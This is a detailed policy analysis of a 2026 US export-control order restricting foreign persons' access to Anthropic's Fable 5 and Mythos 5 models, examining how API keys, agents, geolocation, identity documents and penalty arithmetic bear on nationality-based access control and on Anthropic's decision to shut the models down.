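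The bigger difficulty for Anthropic is that its customers control these settings. It could not have created the right groups on 12 June because it lacked the personnel records. If customers had created them, Anthropic would still have had to trust them about who belonged in each group. The 2014 guide suggests making such claims more useful by storing a measure of confidence with each attribute, based on who supplied it and how recently someone checked it. A provider could then accept a status that an employer's export-control office confirmed last month and reject one that an office manager typed in two years ago.

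The order also covered Anthropic's own employees, who should be the easiest group to sort because the company can look up their immigration status and link it to their work accounts. Enforcing the rule is likely to be harder. Employees may reach a model through research tools, test systems and automated jobs as well as a chat window, and some of these may run under shared credentials. Engineers who can open the weights directly don't have to pass through the checks built for customers. A nationality rule for staff therefore needs enforcement points throughout the company's internal systems.

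#### People behind someone else's key

When a program sends a request, the provider may not know which person is involved, so even a perfect list of everyone's nationality would not help. Anthropic's *Workspaces* explains that each API customer is an organisation, which can divide its work among workspaces for different teams or projects. Every request runs in exactly one workspace, and each response normally includes identifiers for the request, the organisation and the workspace, none of which names a person.

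Only some keys are tied to a particular person. A personal key acts as a specific user and stops working in a workspace soon after an administrator removes that user from it. Claude Code creates a separate key for each user who signs in with a developer account. But an older type, the workspace key, has no owner and keeps working after its creator leaves. Anthropic also offers keys for service accounts, which represent programs rather than people.

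These distinctions are fairly new. In October 2025, Anthropic still described API keys as belonging to the organisation rather than to individual users. OpenAI now records the name, email address and project role of a key's owner, and it checks the user's permissions as well as the key's for requests within a project. A provider that requires personal keys can tell a customer's employees apart much better than one that accepts any key the customer creates.

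Even so, a personal key identifies only its owner. Suppose an American engineer in Denver puts hers in a settings file so that her team's testing software can run overnight. Ten colleagues can then call Fable 5 in her name, including one who works from Warsaw. Her company may have a log that shows who started each test, but to Anthropic every call appears to come from the American engineer.

An app built on the API brings in users the provider has never dealt with. The Brazilian accountant in Chicago has an account with the company that makes her expenses software, and that company has an API key from Anthropic. Her employer has the information the rule needs, her immigration status, but may not know that the software calls Claude. Anthropic could restrict access to Claude, but it knows about the app maker and not about her.

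The app maker is in the best position to refuse her, but it may not have built a way to do so. A business customer of Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, asked on the company's forum for a way to restrict models for particular team members (shahar_imagene, *Per-member model access controls for enterprise teams*). According to the undated reply, Cursor was exploring the idea but had nothing generally available yet. But Devin, a rival coding tool, lets administrators at US federal customers set a list of permitted models for each team and then narrow it for particular groups.

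Apps can also hide which model is answering. Many choose a model automatically, or switch to another when their usual one is busy. A company could therefore block its foreign staff from choosing Fable 5 in a menu while its app still sends their questions to that model. A law firm's note on Mondaq told companies to check model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback behaviour for anything that might still lead to Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

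A customer that buys model access through a cloud reseller may have an excellent system for sorting its own users, but the model company sees little of it. AWS says Anthropic requires first-time Bedrock customers to fill in a form with their intended use and a website address. A setup guide by RunsOn, a software vendor, shows that the form also has fields for company name, industry and intended users. The customer fills it in once, and other accounts in the same AWS organisation inherit the result. The customer gets access as soon as it submits the form, and one of Amazon's connection points does not require the form.

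That information describes a company and its plans, while the facts about individuals are in the tags that the customer attaches to its own users. An American defence contractor could accurately tag every employee's citizenship and block foreign employees from Fable 5, while a start-up could leave its users untagged. Amazon could refuse either customer outright, but it cannot get nationality data from the start-up's account if the start-up never entered it.

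Regional settings control where a model runs, not who can use it. Anthropic, for example, lets customers restrict a workspace's inference, the computing that produces an answer, to the United States. A developer in Toronto could still use that workspace and get her answers from servers in Virginia, so the setting would not help satisfy a rule about foreign users.

#### When a software agent makes the call

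Agents make it harder to say who the user is, even in principle. Suppose an American manager at a company in Seattle sets up an agent to fix bugs. Months later, an Indian engineer on the manager's team, who is in the country on a work visa, files a bug report. An hour after that, with nobody at a keyboard, the agent picks up the report, calls Fable 5 with a service account's key and saves the repaired code where the whole team can read it.

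Hu and colleagues allow a program to be a user, but only if it acts on behalf of a person or organisation with the authority to do what it does. This is enough for most access rules, because it is clear who will answer for a mistake. Under a nationality rule, however, the result depends on whom the program acts for. If the agent acts for the manager or for the company, which is set up under US law, no foreign person is involved. If it acts for the engineer, the request needs a licence. If the order applies to whoever receives the answer, the nationality of everyone who can read the repaired code also matters.

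A company could reduce the problem by making every program pass along a verified identifier for the person who started the task. This would cover the engineer's bug report if the company treated her as that person, but it would not help with a job that runs every night for nobody in particular. The identifier would also have to remain intact through each handover between the agent, the app maker, the cloud company and the model company, and the model company would have to trust all the others.

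### Measuring how coarse a control is

The provider faces the same problem on every route. It can tell users apart only by what it has on record about them, such as billing country, plan, employer and key. Users with identical records form a cell, which the provider can only allow or block as a whole. A shared key puts everyone who uses it into a single cell, and so does an app that passes on nothing about its users.

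For each cell, let *n* be the number of people in it and *c* the number whom the rule covers, here the foreign persons. Opening the cell lets through *c* people who should have been refused. Closing it refuses *n* − *c* people who should have got in. Across the whole service:

- leakage is the sum of *c* over all the open cells;
- overblocking is the sum of *n* − *c* over all the closed cells.

A control is too coarse for a rule if at least one cell contains both kinds of people, so that *c* is more than zero but less than *n*. Any policy the provider writes must then either leak or overblock. Whether a control is too coarse depends on the rule as well as the system. For example, a control plane that records only billing country is too coarse for a rule about citizenship, though it can apply a rule about billing country.

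If the rule allows no leakage, *c* must be zero in every open cell. The provider therefore has to close any cell that contains even one foreign person, which also cuts off every American in it.

In a hypothetical example, a provider has 2,200 users, 1,150 of them US persons and 1,050 foreign, and its records divide them into three cells.

| Cell | US persons | Foreign persons | With no leakage allowed |
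|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers with a US billing address | 900 | 100 | Closed |
| Consumers with a foreign billing address | 50 | 950 | Closed |
| Staff whose US status an employer has verified | 200 | 0 | Open |

To keep out every foreign person, the provider can give access only to verified staff. This blocks 2,000 people, including 950 of the 1,150 US persons (83 per cent). If the provider also admitted consumers with a US billing address, 900 more US persons would gain access and only 50 would remain blocked, but 100 foreign persons would also get in.

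The 200 staff keep their access only because somebody verified their status and the provider has a record of it. If there were no record and these staff were also billed in the United States, they would fall into the same cell as the US-billed consumers, which would then hold 1,100 US persons and 100 foreign ones. Both remaining cells would contain foreigners, so the provider would have to block all 2,200 people. This is roughly the position Anthropic described in June.

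A real provider is worse off than the example suggests, because it does not know *c*. In the table, 100 of the US-billed consumers are foreign, but the provider would see only 1,000 accounts with American addresses. Even if a cell contains no foreigners, the provider cannot safely open it without evidence of that.

A large cell can be almost certain to contain foreign users, even if they are rare. Suppose that one user in a hundred is foreign and that users fall into cells independently of one another. The chance that a cell of ten people contains no foreigner is about 90 per cent. For a cell of 1,000 people, it is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so any cell based on something as broad as country or plan would have had far more than 1,000 users.

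Recording more attributes divides users into smaller cells. This cannot increase the minimum overblocking that a no-leakage rule requires, but it may not reduce it either. The provider in the example could split its US-billed consumers into free and paying customers, but it would have to block both groups if both included foreign persons. Splitting them further by account age or favourite language might not help either. A new attribute helps only if it produces a cell that the provider has good reason to believe contains no foreign persons.

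A correct record of everyone's nationality would eliminate both leakage and overblocking for people the provider can identify. A partial record would also help. If the provider verified 300 of the 900 Americans among its US-billed consumers, it could put those 300 in a separate group and restore their access the same day, while the other 600 would stay blocked. But verification can fail. If three foreign persons passed the checks with borrowed documents, they would gain access too, and the provider could not detect the error from its records.

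## Could location, payment or identity checks sort users by nationality?

To apply the June order person by person, Anthropic would have had to work out each user's status from information it could collect, or ask for proof. The obvious sources are the user's network address, phone number, payment card, driving licence and passport, and statements from the user or their employer.

The table shows how each check would classify three people. Under the export regulations, the engineer is a foreign person and the other two are US persons.

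| Signal | Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco | Indian citizen with a green card in Ohio | US citizen on a trip to Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Looks American | Looks American | Usually looks French |
| Phone number | Looks American if she has a local number | Looks American | Looks American |
| Payment card | Looks American if she banks locally | Looks American | Looks American |
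| Own declaration | Whatever she says | Whatever she says | Whatever he says |
| Employer's attestation | Foreign person, if the employer has checked | US person, if the employer has checked | US person, if the employer has checked |
| US driving licence | No citizenship shown in most states | No citizenship shown in most states | No citizenship shown in most states |
| Passport | Indian | Indian | American |

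The engineer looks American on most of these signals. Her passport shows that she is Indian, but the green-card holder, whom the order did not cover, also has an Indian passport.

A rule based only on nationality would admit an American in Paris, but a location check would wrongly block him. The June order, read literally, excluded him anyway.

### Network addresses

Every request to a website comes from a network address, a number that the user's internet company assigns. Several firms sell databases that match ranges of addresses to places, so a provider can look up a user's probable country almost instantly, without asking her.

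These databases identify countries accurately. Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Prefix*, tested four of them on 37,302 observations from 175 countries, using schools and measurement devices with known coordinates. Each database put fewer than 1% of the observations in the wrong country.

They were much worse at finding the right place within a country, with a median error of 3 to 16 km on fixed connections and 179 to 207 km on mobile networks. Errors within a country matter less for a national rule. More than half of the Asian observations were off by over 100 km, yet Asia had the fewest wrong-country errors, because most of the misplaced users were still placed in the right country.

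The wrong-country errors tended to cluster. Two of the databases each placed 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States. A provider that used either database to keep foreigners out would have let in everyone on those connections.

The 1% figure is also favourable, because Nabi and colleagues removed addresses that appeared in more than one place, which probably belonged to shared connections or to services that mask a user's location. Their result therefore measures accidental error and leaves out most deliberate evasion. Evasion does happen. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* listed "Account creation from an unsupported location" among the reasons for banning accounts, but Anthropic gave no count there, so the size of the problem is unclear.

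Travellers can also appear to be in the wrong country without trying to. Jang, Varvello and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Airalo Ecosystem*, studied Airalo, which sells mobile data plans to travellers and has had more than 5 million customers. They tested its plans in 24 countries. In 21 of them the phone was roaming, and its traffic often entered the public internet in another country. Phones in France and Uzbekistan appeared to be in the United States, while phones in China, Japan and Pakistan appeared to be in Singapore.

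Ordinary roaming can have a similar effect. A traveller's home operator often carries their data back to its own network and assigns the IP address there. The American in Paris may appear to be in the United States when he uses his usual phone plan, and in France when he joins the hotel's wifi.

Even a perfect database would correctly put the engineer in San Francisco, and so let her through.

### Phone numbers and payment cards

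Many online services send a code to a user's phone to check that she controls the number. The number's prefix gives a rough idea of where an operator issued it, though Canada and much of the Caribbean share the +1 country code with the United States.

Checking a phone number does not establish the user's nationality. Foreign students and workers usually get an American number soon after they arrive, and some keep it when they go home. An American who has lived in London for ten years probably has a British number. The mobile operator may also have no connection with the user's nationality or the country she is in. Jang and colleagues give the example of an American in Italy whose phone uses a profile from a Polish operator.

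A payment card carries more information, because its first digits identify the bank that issued it and the bank can confirm the billing address. The bank will also have checked the customer's identity. But the card company does not pass the customer's citizenship to the merchant, and American banks open accounts for foreign residents.

The provider also has no card details for users on a free plan, and requiring a card from everyone would shut out Americans who don't have one. Some people pay with a card that belongs to a parent, spouse or employer, in which case the provider learns about the cardholder rather than the user.

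Phone number and card checks can still help against fraud, since collecting many numbers or cards takes money and effort. But they can enforce a nationality rule only if it is hard for a foreigner to get even one.

### What users and employers declare

The simplest check is to ask every user about their status. A provider could start doing this immediately, and users wouldn't have to upload a document or wait for a decision. It would identify foreign users who read the question carefully and answer honestly, but the users a government worries about most have the strongest reason to lie.

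Honest people can also answer a nationality question incorrectly. A green-card holder who is asked "Are you a foreign national?" may reasonably say yes, although she is not one under the export regulations. *Reports of Identity Checks and Nationality Controls on Fable 5 Are Unconfirmed* (2026), a TechJack Solutions news brief about the June order, wrongly lists green-card holders among the people covered. A better question would list the groups that count as US persons.

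An employer's statement is more reliable, because the employer may have seen the employee's papers and has something to lose if it lies. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026), in its advice on the June order, told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to evaluate users' nationality. A defence contractor probably has such controls already.

Most employers have less reason to keep this information. American firms must check that new hires are allowed to work in the country, but an engineer on a work visa passes that check just as a citizen does. A firm that wanted to vouch for its staff would have to record their status separately, update the record when someone got a green card, and check contractors too.

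### Driving licences and passports

Many companies accept a driving licence as identification because it links a face to a name and date of birth. But most US states leave citizenship off the licence, and foreign nationals in the country on a visa can get one, as Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* pointed out during the shutdown. The engineer could honestly pass an identity check with her own California licence.

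A passport provides the missing information about nationality. The State Department defines it as a document that "verifies the identity and nationality of the bearer", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Passport Services* (2026). A US passport is therefore good evidence that the rule does not apply to its holder.

The main problem with checking passports is that about half of Americans do not have one. The State Department puts the share with a passport at 48% in 2024, up from 5% in 1990. USAFacts' *How many US passports are issued each year?* gives a total of 183.2 million valid passports in fiscal 2025, which would suggest a somewhat higher share. But one person can hold both a passport book and a passport card, so there are fewer holders than passports (USAFacts, *How many US passports are in circulation?*).

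Passport checks fail for an American who has never left Ohio and has no passport, even though she had the clearest right to use Fable 5 on any reading of the June order. They work well for an American in Paris, who needed a passport to travel there.

Other documents can prove citizenship, including birth certificates and naturalisation certificates. But a survey by the Brennan Center for Justice (2024), a law and policy institute, and the University of Maryland's Center for Democracy and Civic Engagement found that 9.1% of voting-age US citizens, or 21.3 million people, lacked ready access to any proof of citizenship. At least 3.8 million of them had none at all.

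Roughly half of Americans have no passport, while only about one in eleven voting-age citizens has no proof of citizenship within reach. The two figures cover different populations, but the gap between them is large. Most people who have proof but no passport presumably rely on a birth certificate, which has no photograph. An online checker can't compare it with a selfie, so anyone who has obtained somebody else's certificate could submit it.

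For the same reason, a check that accepts only photo documents would block far more Americans than the 9.1%. Accepting birth certificates as well would block fewer of them but let more impostors through.

If the provider accepts only a US passport, it will refuse the green-card holder. It would have to accept green cards too, and some proof of protected status from refugees, who may have no passport from the country they fled. A dual citizen could also show her French passport and appear foreign, although she has an American one.

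Americans without a passport could apply for one, but this takes time. The State Department issued a record 27.3 million passports in fiscal 2025. In fiscal 2023, it received an unprecedented number of applications, which raised enough concern about delays that Congress's audit office examined its ability to process them on time (GAO 2025). A wave of applications from people who wanted to use an AI model would join the same queue as applications from travelers.

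### What Anthropic and OpenAI check now

Both companies already ask some customers for identity documents, usually to prevent fraud and abuse or to control access to sensitive features. Neither describes its checks as a test of citizenship.

Anthropic may require individuals to show a physical photo ID and take a live selfie, according to the current version of its *Identity verification on Claude*. It accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries, so a French user with a French identity card can pass, as can the engineer with her California licence. Anthropic said in the earlier version of the page that a check typically takes under five minutes, so it would not have delayed people with the right papers much.

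Organisations that Anthropic asks to verify must give their legal name, address and registration number, along with a photo ID for the person who applies. These checks come closer to what the export rule requires because they can show whether a company is set up under US law, but they don't show who works there.

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes a similar pair of checks. OpenAI may compare a business's details with official registration or tax records, and may ask an individual for a government ID and a selfie. The documents it accepts include residence permits and employment authorisation cards. The United States issues employment authorisation cards to non-citizens, so passing the ID check does not establish citizenship.

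One person can complete the identity check for an organisation whose other members include foreign persons. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, but this limit doesn't identify the other members.

OpenAI also checks some people outside its developer platform. It occasionally asks users for ID to confirm that they are eligible for its services, according to its help page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* People who want its advanced security tools must pass a government ID check, "know-your-customer" identity checks and checks on the health of their device, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. OpenAI says approval for its Daybreak security programme is not automatic and depends partly on the intended use. These checks help OpenAI decide whether to trust someone with a capability, so a trustworthy Canadian security researcher may well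 pass them.

#### Errors and appeals

Document checks can accept a forged or borrowed document, and they can reject a genuine one because the photograph is blurred. Anthropic's and OpenAI's help pages give no rate for either kind of error. Anthropic says people can fix most failures by retaking the photo in better light or using a different ID.

OpenAI says nobody can manually override a result, although some users may be able to retry or appeal. One user complained in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, that OpenAI kept refusing him after he had passed the document check. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but if a nationality check wrongly refused an American and the company offered no way to appeal, that person would have the same difficulty.

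#### The July privacy policy

According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, from 8 July 2026 the company may ask users to confirm their age or identity. The change applies only to the consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max), not to Team and Enterprise customers or the developer platform. An Anthropic engineer quoted by Gizmodo said it would affect "only a small subset of users".

The engineer denied that the policy change had any connection with the models, and the dates support him. Anthropic published the new policy on 8 June, the day before it launched Fable 5 and four days before the order arrived. It had been working towards age checks since December and had announced its partnership with Persona, which runs the checks, in April. Because of the timing, some people took the change for a way to bring back Fable 5, and Techzine (2026) suggested this as a possible motive.

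The policy does give Anthropic some of the data that a nationality check would need. ConductAtlas, a site that compares versions of company policies, reproduces a new clause on "Verification Data", which covers an image of the user's ID, the information on it, photos or video of the user, and measurements of the face. If the ID is a passport, that information includes nationality. Anthropic promises to use the data only to confirm who people are, though it also gives compliance with legal obligations as one reason for the checks. If a law required it, Anthropic could probably identify the nationality of users who had submitted a passport, but they are a small share of the few users whose identity is checked.

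#### What verified users give up

The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* drew attention to the facial measurements. A leak of this data would be hard to repair because users can change a stolen password but not their faces. Anthropic says that Persona holds the images and that Anthropic does not copy them to its own systems. This reduces the number of copies, but users still have to trust Persona. Gizmodo reports that Discord dropped a planned partnership with Persona after researchers found that Persona had checked people's biometric data against government watchlists.

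An identity check also takes away users' anonymity. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts, affairs and political views. An account with a throwaway email address gives them some protection if someone later obtains the conversations, but a passport scan removes it. The new policy allows Anthropic to share personal data with authorities when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary, for example to comply with the law or prevent serious harm. A dissident abroad who uses Claude to translate documents may stop because of the risk.

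The checker could reduce these drawbacks by recording only "US person: yes" and the date, then deleting the document. The provider would still have what it needs to apply the rule, and a thief would find much less. But suspected mistakes would be harder to investigate, because nobody could look at the document again.

### False reports of a nationality check on Fable 5

During the shutdown, some websites reported that Anthropic had solved the problem. TechJack Solutions' *AI Regulation News Today* (2026) claimed that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had returned around 18 June with mandatory identity verification and "nationality-based geo-fencing". It attributed this to an Anthropic announcement, but noted that its source link was broken and that nobody had independently confirmed the details.

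The report was false. On 22 June TechJack Solutions published a correction saying that both models were still suspended and that Anthropic had announced no such checks. Two days later *Claude Fable 5 Restored* (Shah, 2026) repeated the original story and cited TechJack as the source. It added technical details, including a "cryptographic validation" of each user's residence and passport status, and a diagram of how requests moved through the system.

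Fable 5 returned only on 1 July, after Commerce had lifted the controls, and Anthropic announced no nationality check. The June episode is therefore not an example of a provider sorting the public by nationality. The 18 June reports do not prove that it can be done, because the system they described did not exist.

### How accurate would a filter have to be?

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model has 100 million users, of whom 80 million are foreign persons and 20 million are US persons. Let *m* be the share of foreign persons whom a filter misses, and *b* the share of US persons whom it wrongly blocks. Then:

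- leakage = 80 million × *m*
- overblocking = 20 million × *b*

A filter that catches 99% of foreign persons (*m* = 1%) still lets 800,000 through. If it also wrongly blocks 10% of US persons, 2 million Americans and permanent residents lose access. The 10% is an assumption, but it is close to the 9.1% of voting-age citizens without ready proof of citizenship.

If the filter accepted only US passports, and these users held passports at the same rate as other Americans, it would block 52% of the US persons, or 10.4 million people. The figure might be lower, since people who pay for new AI models may travel more than average. But if all 10.4 million applied for passports, they would add more than a third to the State Department's record annual passport total.

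To keep leakage below 100 people, the filter would have to miss fewer than one foreign person in 800,000. A rule that allows no leakage is harder to meet. If the errors are independent and the miss rate is *m*, the chance that no foreign person gets through is roughly *e* to the power of −80 million × *m*. For that chance to reach 99%, the filter could miss only about one foreign person in 8 billion.

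Combining several checks might keep out more foreign persons, but it would also block more Americans. Suppose a provider requires an American network address, phone number and payment card, and each check on its own misses 1% of foreign persons. If the errors were independent, all three checks would miss only one foreign person in a million, and 80 would get in. But anyone who failed a single check would be blocked. If each check independently blocked 10% of US persons, together they would block 27%, or 5.4 million people.

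The errors are not independent, though. The engineer in San Francisco passes all three checks because she lives in the United States. If 1 million of the 80 million foreign users live there and have local phones and bank accounts, up to a million people get through, however accurate each check is. Checking her driving licence as well would not exclude her. To distinguish her from an American neighbour, the provider needs evidence of citizenship or immigration status, which depends on documents that many Americans do not have.

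A government might accept 800,000 foreign users getting through, especially if most of them want help with ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets. The filter would still have kept out 79.2 million others. But it would be much less effective against a foreign intelligence service than against foreign users overall, because the 1% it misses would include most of the people trying hardest to get in.

### Banks already check their customers

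One objection is that a company that serves hundreds of millions of people, and charges many of them, should be able to check identities as other businesses do. Banks verify customers' identities before opening accounts, and sellers of controlled goods find out who is buying.

Identity checks are possible at scale. Anthropic and OpenAI already have the tools, and a check that takes under five minutes is a modest burden for someone with a passport to hand. With a few months' notice, a provider could verify a large share of its American customers.

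But banks mostly need to confirm that the person opening an account is who she claims to be, and they are free to accept her if she is Indian. If a bank confuses a green card with a work visa, it usually still has a lawful customer. A provider that made the same mistake under the June order would either have broken the rule or cut off someone entitled to use the model.

Sellers of controlled technology are the closer comparison because they have to ask about nationality. But they usually make large sales to few customers, so they can spend hours on each buyer in a way that the provider of a free chatbot cannot.

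## Was switching the models off for everyone the only way to comply?

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* noted that the June order did not tell Anthropic to close its models to the general public. But switching Fable 5 off for everyone was probably the only way to comply that evening. The case for a full shutdown is weaker for Mythos 5, which had only a few customers, and for the two and a half weeks that followed.

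### What Anthropic said about its decision

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said only that it had to disable both models for all customers "to ensure compliance". In its post of 30 June, it explained more fully that the order took effect immediately and that it had no real-time nationality check. The company did not come up with this explanation afterwards, since eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* had already attributed much the same reason to it in mid-June.

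PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* went further, reporting that, according to Anthropic, cutting off all users was "the only way" to comply, though that wording is the presenter's. Neither of Anthropic's posts mentions a narrower option that the company considered and rejected.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a technical account of what its systems could have done that night, and no outside body seems to have assessed this. The closest thing is *The Fable Fiasco*, from the think tank R Street Institute, which called compliance "completely impossible" without a full shutdown because sign-up forms don't ask about nationality and users can easily disguise their location. These are general facts about online services, and R Street did not inspect Anthropic's systems. Still, Anthropic's explanation is consistent with the records described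 in its help pages, and it is convincing for a consumer service with hundreds of millions of users.

### How much time Anthropic had

The government had asked for a shutdown before it sent the letter. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its latest model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models.

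That deadline would have passed at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm. If the source is right, the 90 minutes that some accounts say Anthropic had to comply with the order actually applied to the earlier demand. Anthropic therefore had several hours' warning that officials wanted the models offline. But nothing public suggests it knew the demand would become a nationality rule, so it had no obvious reason to start building a nationality filter that afternoon.

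R Street says both models were off by midnight, at most about six and a half hours after the letter. If Commerce was right that using the model is an export, every request from a foreign user in those hours was a violation, so even the full shutdown did not comply perfectly.

### The narrower options

The table compares the main options. Apart from the classifier and the shutdown itself, the times are rough estimates.

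| Option | Would it have met the order's terms? | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Block foreign network addresses | No | Hours |
| Keep Fable 5 for businesses that vouch for their staff as US persons | Yes, if the businesses are right | Days for the first few, weeks or months for most |
| Keep Mythos 5 for partners that do the same | Yes, if the partners are right | Days |
| Disable only the hacking abilities | No | Hours for a crude block, about two weeks for a new classifier |
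| Apply for licences | Yes, once Commerce grants them | Unknown, but not one evening |
| Switch off both models for everyone | Yes | Hours |

#### Blocking foreign addresses

Anthropic already refuses accounts from some countries, so it could probably have extended the block to every foreign network address that evening. This would have cut off most users abroad and kept the service running for most Americans in the United States.

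It would also have broken the order, because foreign persons inside the United States would have kept their access. Anthropic could have added a pop-up asking users whether they were US persons, but the published parts of the letter contain no exception for a provider whose users lied.

#### Relying on business customers

Anthropic could have closed Fable 5 to everyone and then reopened it for companies that promised to let only US persons in the United States use it. This is the only narrower option for Fable 5 that would have satisfied the order and that Anthropic could have put in place without the government's help.

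A promise of compliance from customers would not have kept anyone connected on a Friday evening. Anthropic's lawyers would have had to draft it, and each customer would have had to check its staff, its contractors and any software that passed requests to the model. A defence contractor with good records might have managed this over the weekend. Most firms don't keep such records and would have taken much longer. Anthropic would still have been exposed if a customer made a mistake.

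Restricting Mythos 5 by nationality would have been much easier. Only a small number of organisations had it, and Anthropic knew them all and could have contacted them directly. They would have had to remove foreign colleagues from their security teams, which might have been painful, but few enough people were involved to check. Anthropic's point about hundreds of millions of users applies to Fable 5, and it has not explained why it also cut off the Mythos 5 partners for two weeks.

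Anthropic seems to have sorted its own employees by whether they were US persons. The order barred its foreign employees from both models, yet the company tested Fable 5 and trained a new safeguard for it while the order was in force. Unless it broke the order or had unannounced permission, it must have limited this work to US persons. It had personnel files for its employees but no such files for its customers.

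#### Disabling the hacking abilities

Officials were worried about what Fable 5 could do to computer systems, but removing that ability would not have lifted the licence requirement. The requirement applied to "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", in the words of the letter quoted in the Harvard Law Review essay. Even if Fable 5 had refused every question about security, a French user would still have needed a licence to ask it for a recipe.

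This option made more sense before the letter arrived. According to Sacks, officials would have accepted a fix at that point. Anthropic could perhaps have offered that afternoon to send all programming requests to an older model, though this would have made Fable 5 nearly useless to programmers. A more precise fix took longer, as Anthropic worked with the government for about two weeks on the report and on a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

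#### Applying for licences

The letter offered one way to keep serving foreign users, which was to apply for a licence, and explained how to do so. However, Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, according to S&P Global. Anthropic could not have expected three departments to approve a licence that evening, especially under rules that presume refusal. It is unclear whether Anthropic ever applied, and the first relief came only two weeks later.

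### From one evening to eighteen days

Anthropic's explanation becomes less persuasive over time. The lack of a real-time check justified a shutdown on 12 June, but a company can build a slower check in two weeks. Under the order, Anthropic could still serve Americans in the United States who had shown their passports, and it already had a contractor that could inspect them.

When the news broke, the policy analyst Dean W. Ball predicted that people would have to prove their citizenship to use Anthropic's models. Zvi included the comment in *American Government Takes Down Claude*.

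Anthropic worked on the classifier and on talks with officials instead. That was sensible if it expected the order to end soon, and on 12 June it called the dispute "a misunderstanding". A passport check would have restored service only to some Americans, who would have had to hand over sensitive documents for a system that might not be needed two weeks later. Fixing the bypass might restore service to everyone, and Commerce did lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed it. If the order had lasted six months, though, Anthropic would have needed a better reason for keeping verified Americans out.

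### What a violation could cost

The maximum civil penalty under the Export Control Reform Act is $374,474 per violation, according to eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. The government normally raises the figure each year. It could not do so for 2026, the law firm Baker McKenzie explains, because a federal shutdown had left it without the October 2025 price data that the law requires for the calculation.

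The maximum penalty Commerce can impose is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $20 subscription, twice the value is only $40, so the fixed sum applies. For a $1 million contract, the maximum would be $2 million.

Commerce can impose a penalty for each violation, according to its guidelines on CustomsMobile. Nobody has settled what counts as one violation when the export is a conversation with a hosted model. If a foreign user asks 100 questions, the provider's maximum penalty is $374,474 if each user counts as one violation, or about $37 million if each question does.

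Civil liability under the Act is strict, so Commerce does not have to prove that the company was careless or knew it was breaking the rule. If a Canadian passed Anthropic's checks with a borrowed passport, Anthropic could still owe a penalty. Commerce could reduce the fine or bring no case because Anthropic had been careful, but the export would still be unlawful.

Criminal liability requires a wilful violation. The Act allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

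### When partial service would pay

A simple test compares what a provider gains by staying partly open with the fines it can expect. Let *V* be the value of the partial service, *N* the number of foreign users who get through, *p* the chance that Commerce penalises the company for them, and *F* the penalty for each one. Partial service pays if:

*V* > *N* × *p* × *F*

Suppose *p* is 10% and *F* is $370,000, roughly the current maximum. If 50 foreign users get through, the expected penalty is 50 × 0.1 × $370,000, or $1.85 million. If 800,000 get through, as they would with a filter that missed 1% of 80 million foreign users, the expected penalty is $29.6 billion. The next table shows both penalties under the exact maximum and under a higher one that some members of Congress have proposed.

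| Foreign users who get through | *F* = $370,000 | *F* = $374,474 (current) | *F* = $1.2 million (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1.85 million | $1.87 million | $6 million |
| 800,000 | $29.6 billion | $29.96 billion | $96 billion |

The proposed figure comes from a House bill, U.S. Congress' *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2025), and a Senate bill. The Senate bill went to committee on 24 June 2026, while the models were still off. It would also raise the alternative limit from two to four times the transaction's value, according to BillTrack50's *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2026).

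On these numbers, a service limited to vetted businesses could easily be worth running, since its value only has to exceed about $2 million. A service open to every American network address would have to be worth more than $30 billion over a few weeks, which is not plausible. The value of keeping Fable 5 running is also less than its total revenue, because many customers could use Opus 4.8 in the meantime.

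The $30 billion expected fine in the example is unrealistic as a forecast. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* reports that Commerce's export enforcement arm generated $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties in all of fiscal 2025. The expected fine is about 156 times that. If Anthropic instead faced a 10% chance of a single $192 million fine, the expected cost would be $19.2 million, regardless of how many users had got through. A popular model might earn more than this in a few weeks. Whether a broad partial service would have been profitable therefore depends mostly on whether Commerce would have multiplied the fine by the number of users.

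An average also doesn't show how bad the worst outcome could be. With 800,000 users and the current maximum penalty, the company would face a one-in-ten chance of a fine of almost $300 billion. News Times put Anthropic's latest valuation at more than $900 billion, so the fine could cost it about a third of its value. A cautious board might refuse that risk even if the chance were far below 10%.

#### Why prison does not fit the sum

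The test works for fines because a company can weigh one amount of money against another, but a prison sentence isn't an amount of money, and a person would have to serve it. Anthropic could not, for example, ask its chief executive to accept a 2% chance of prison in return for a month of subscription revenue.

The calculation could also make a criminal case more likely. Lutnick's letter had told Anthropic about the licence requirement and threatened criminal penalties. If managers then estimated that 800,000 foreign users would get through, decided that the revenue was worth it and left the service open, a prosecutor could use their estimate as evidence of a wilful violation. A mistake by a company that had tried to exclude every foreign user would look much less wilful.

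### Was the shutdown also a way to put pressure on the government?

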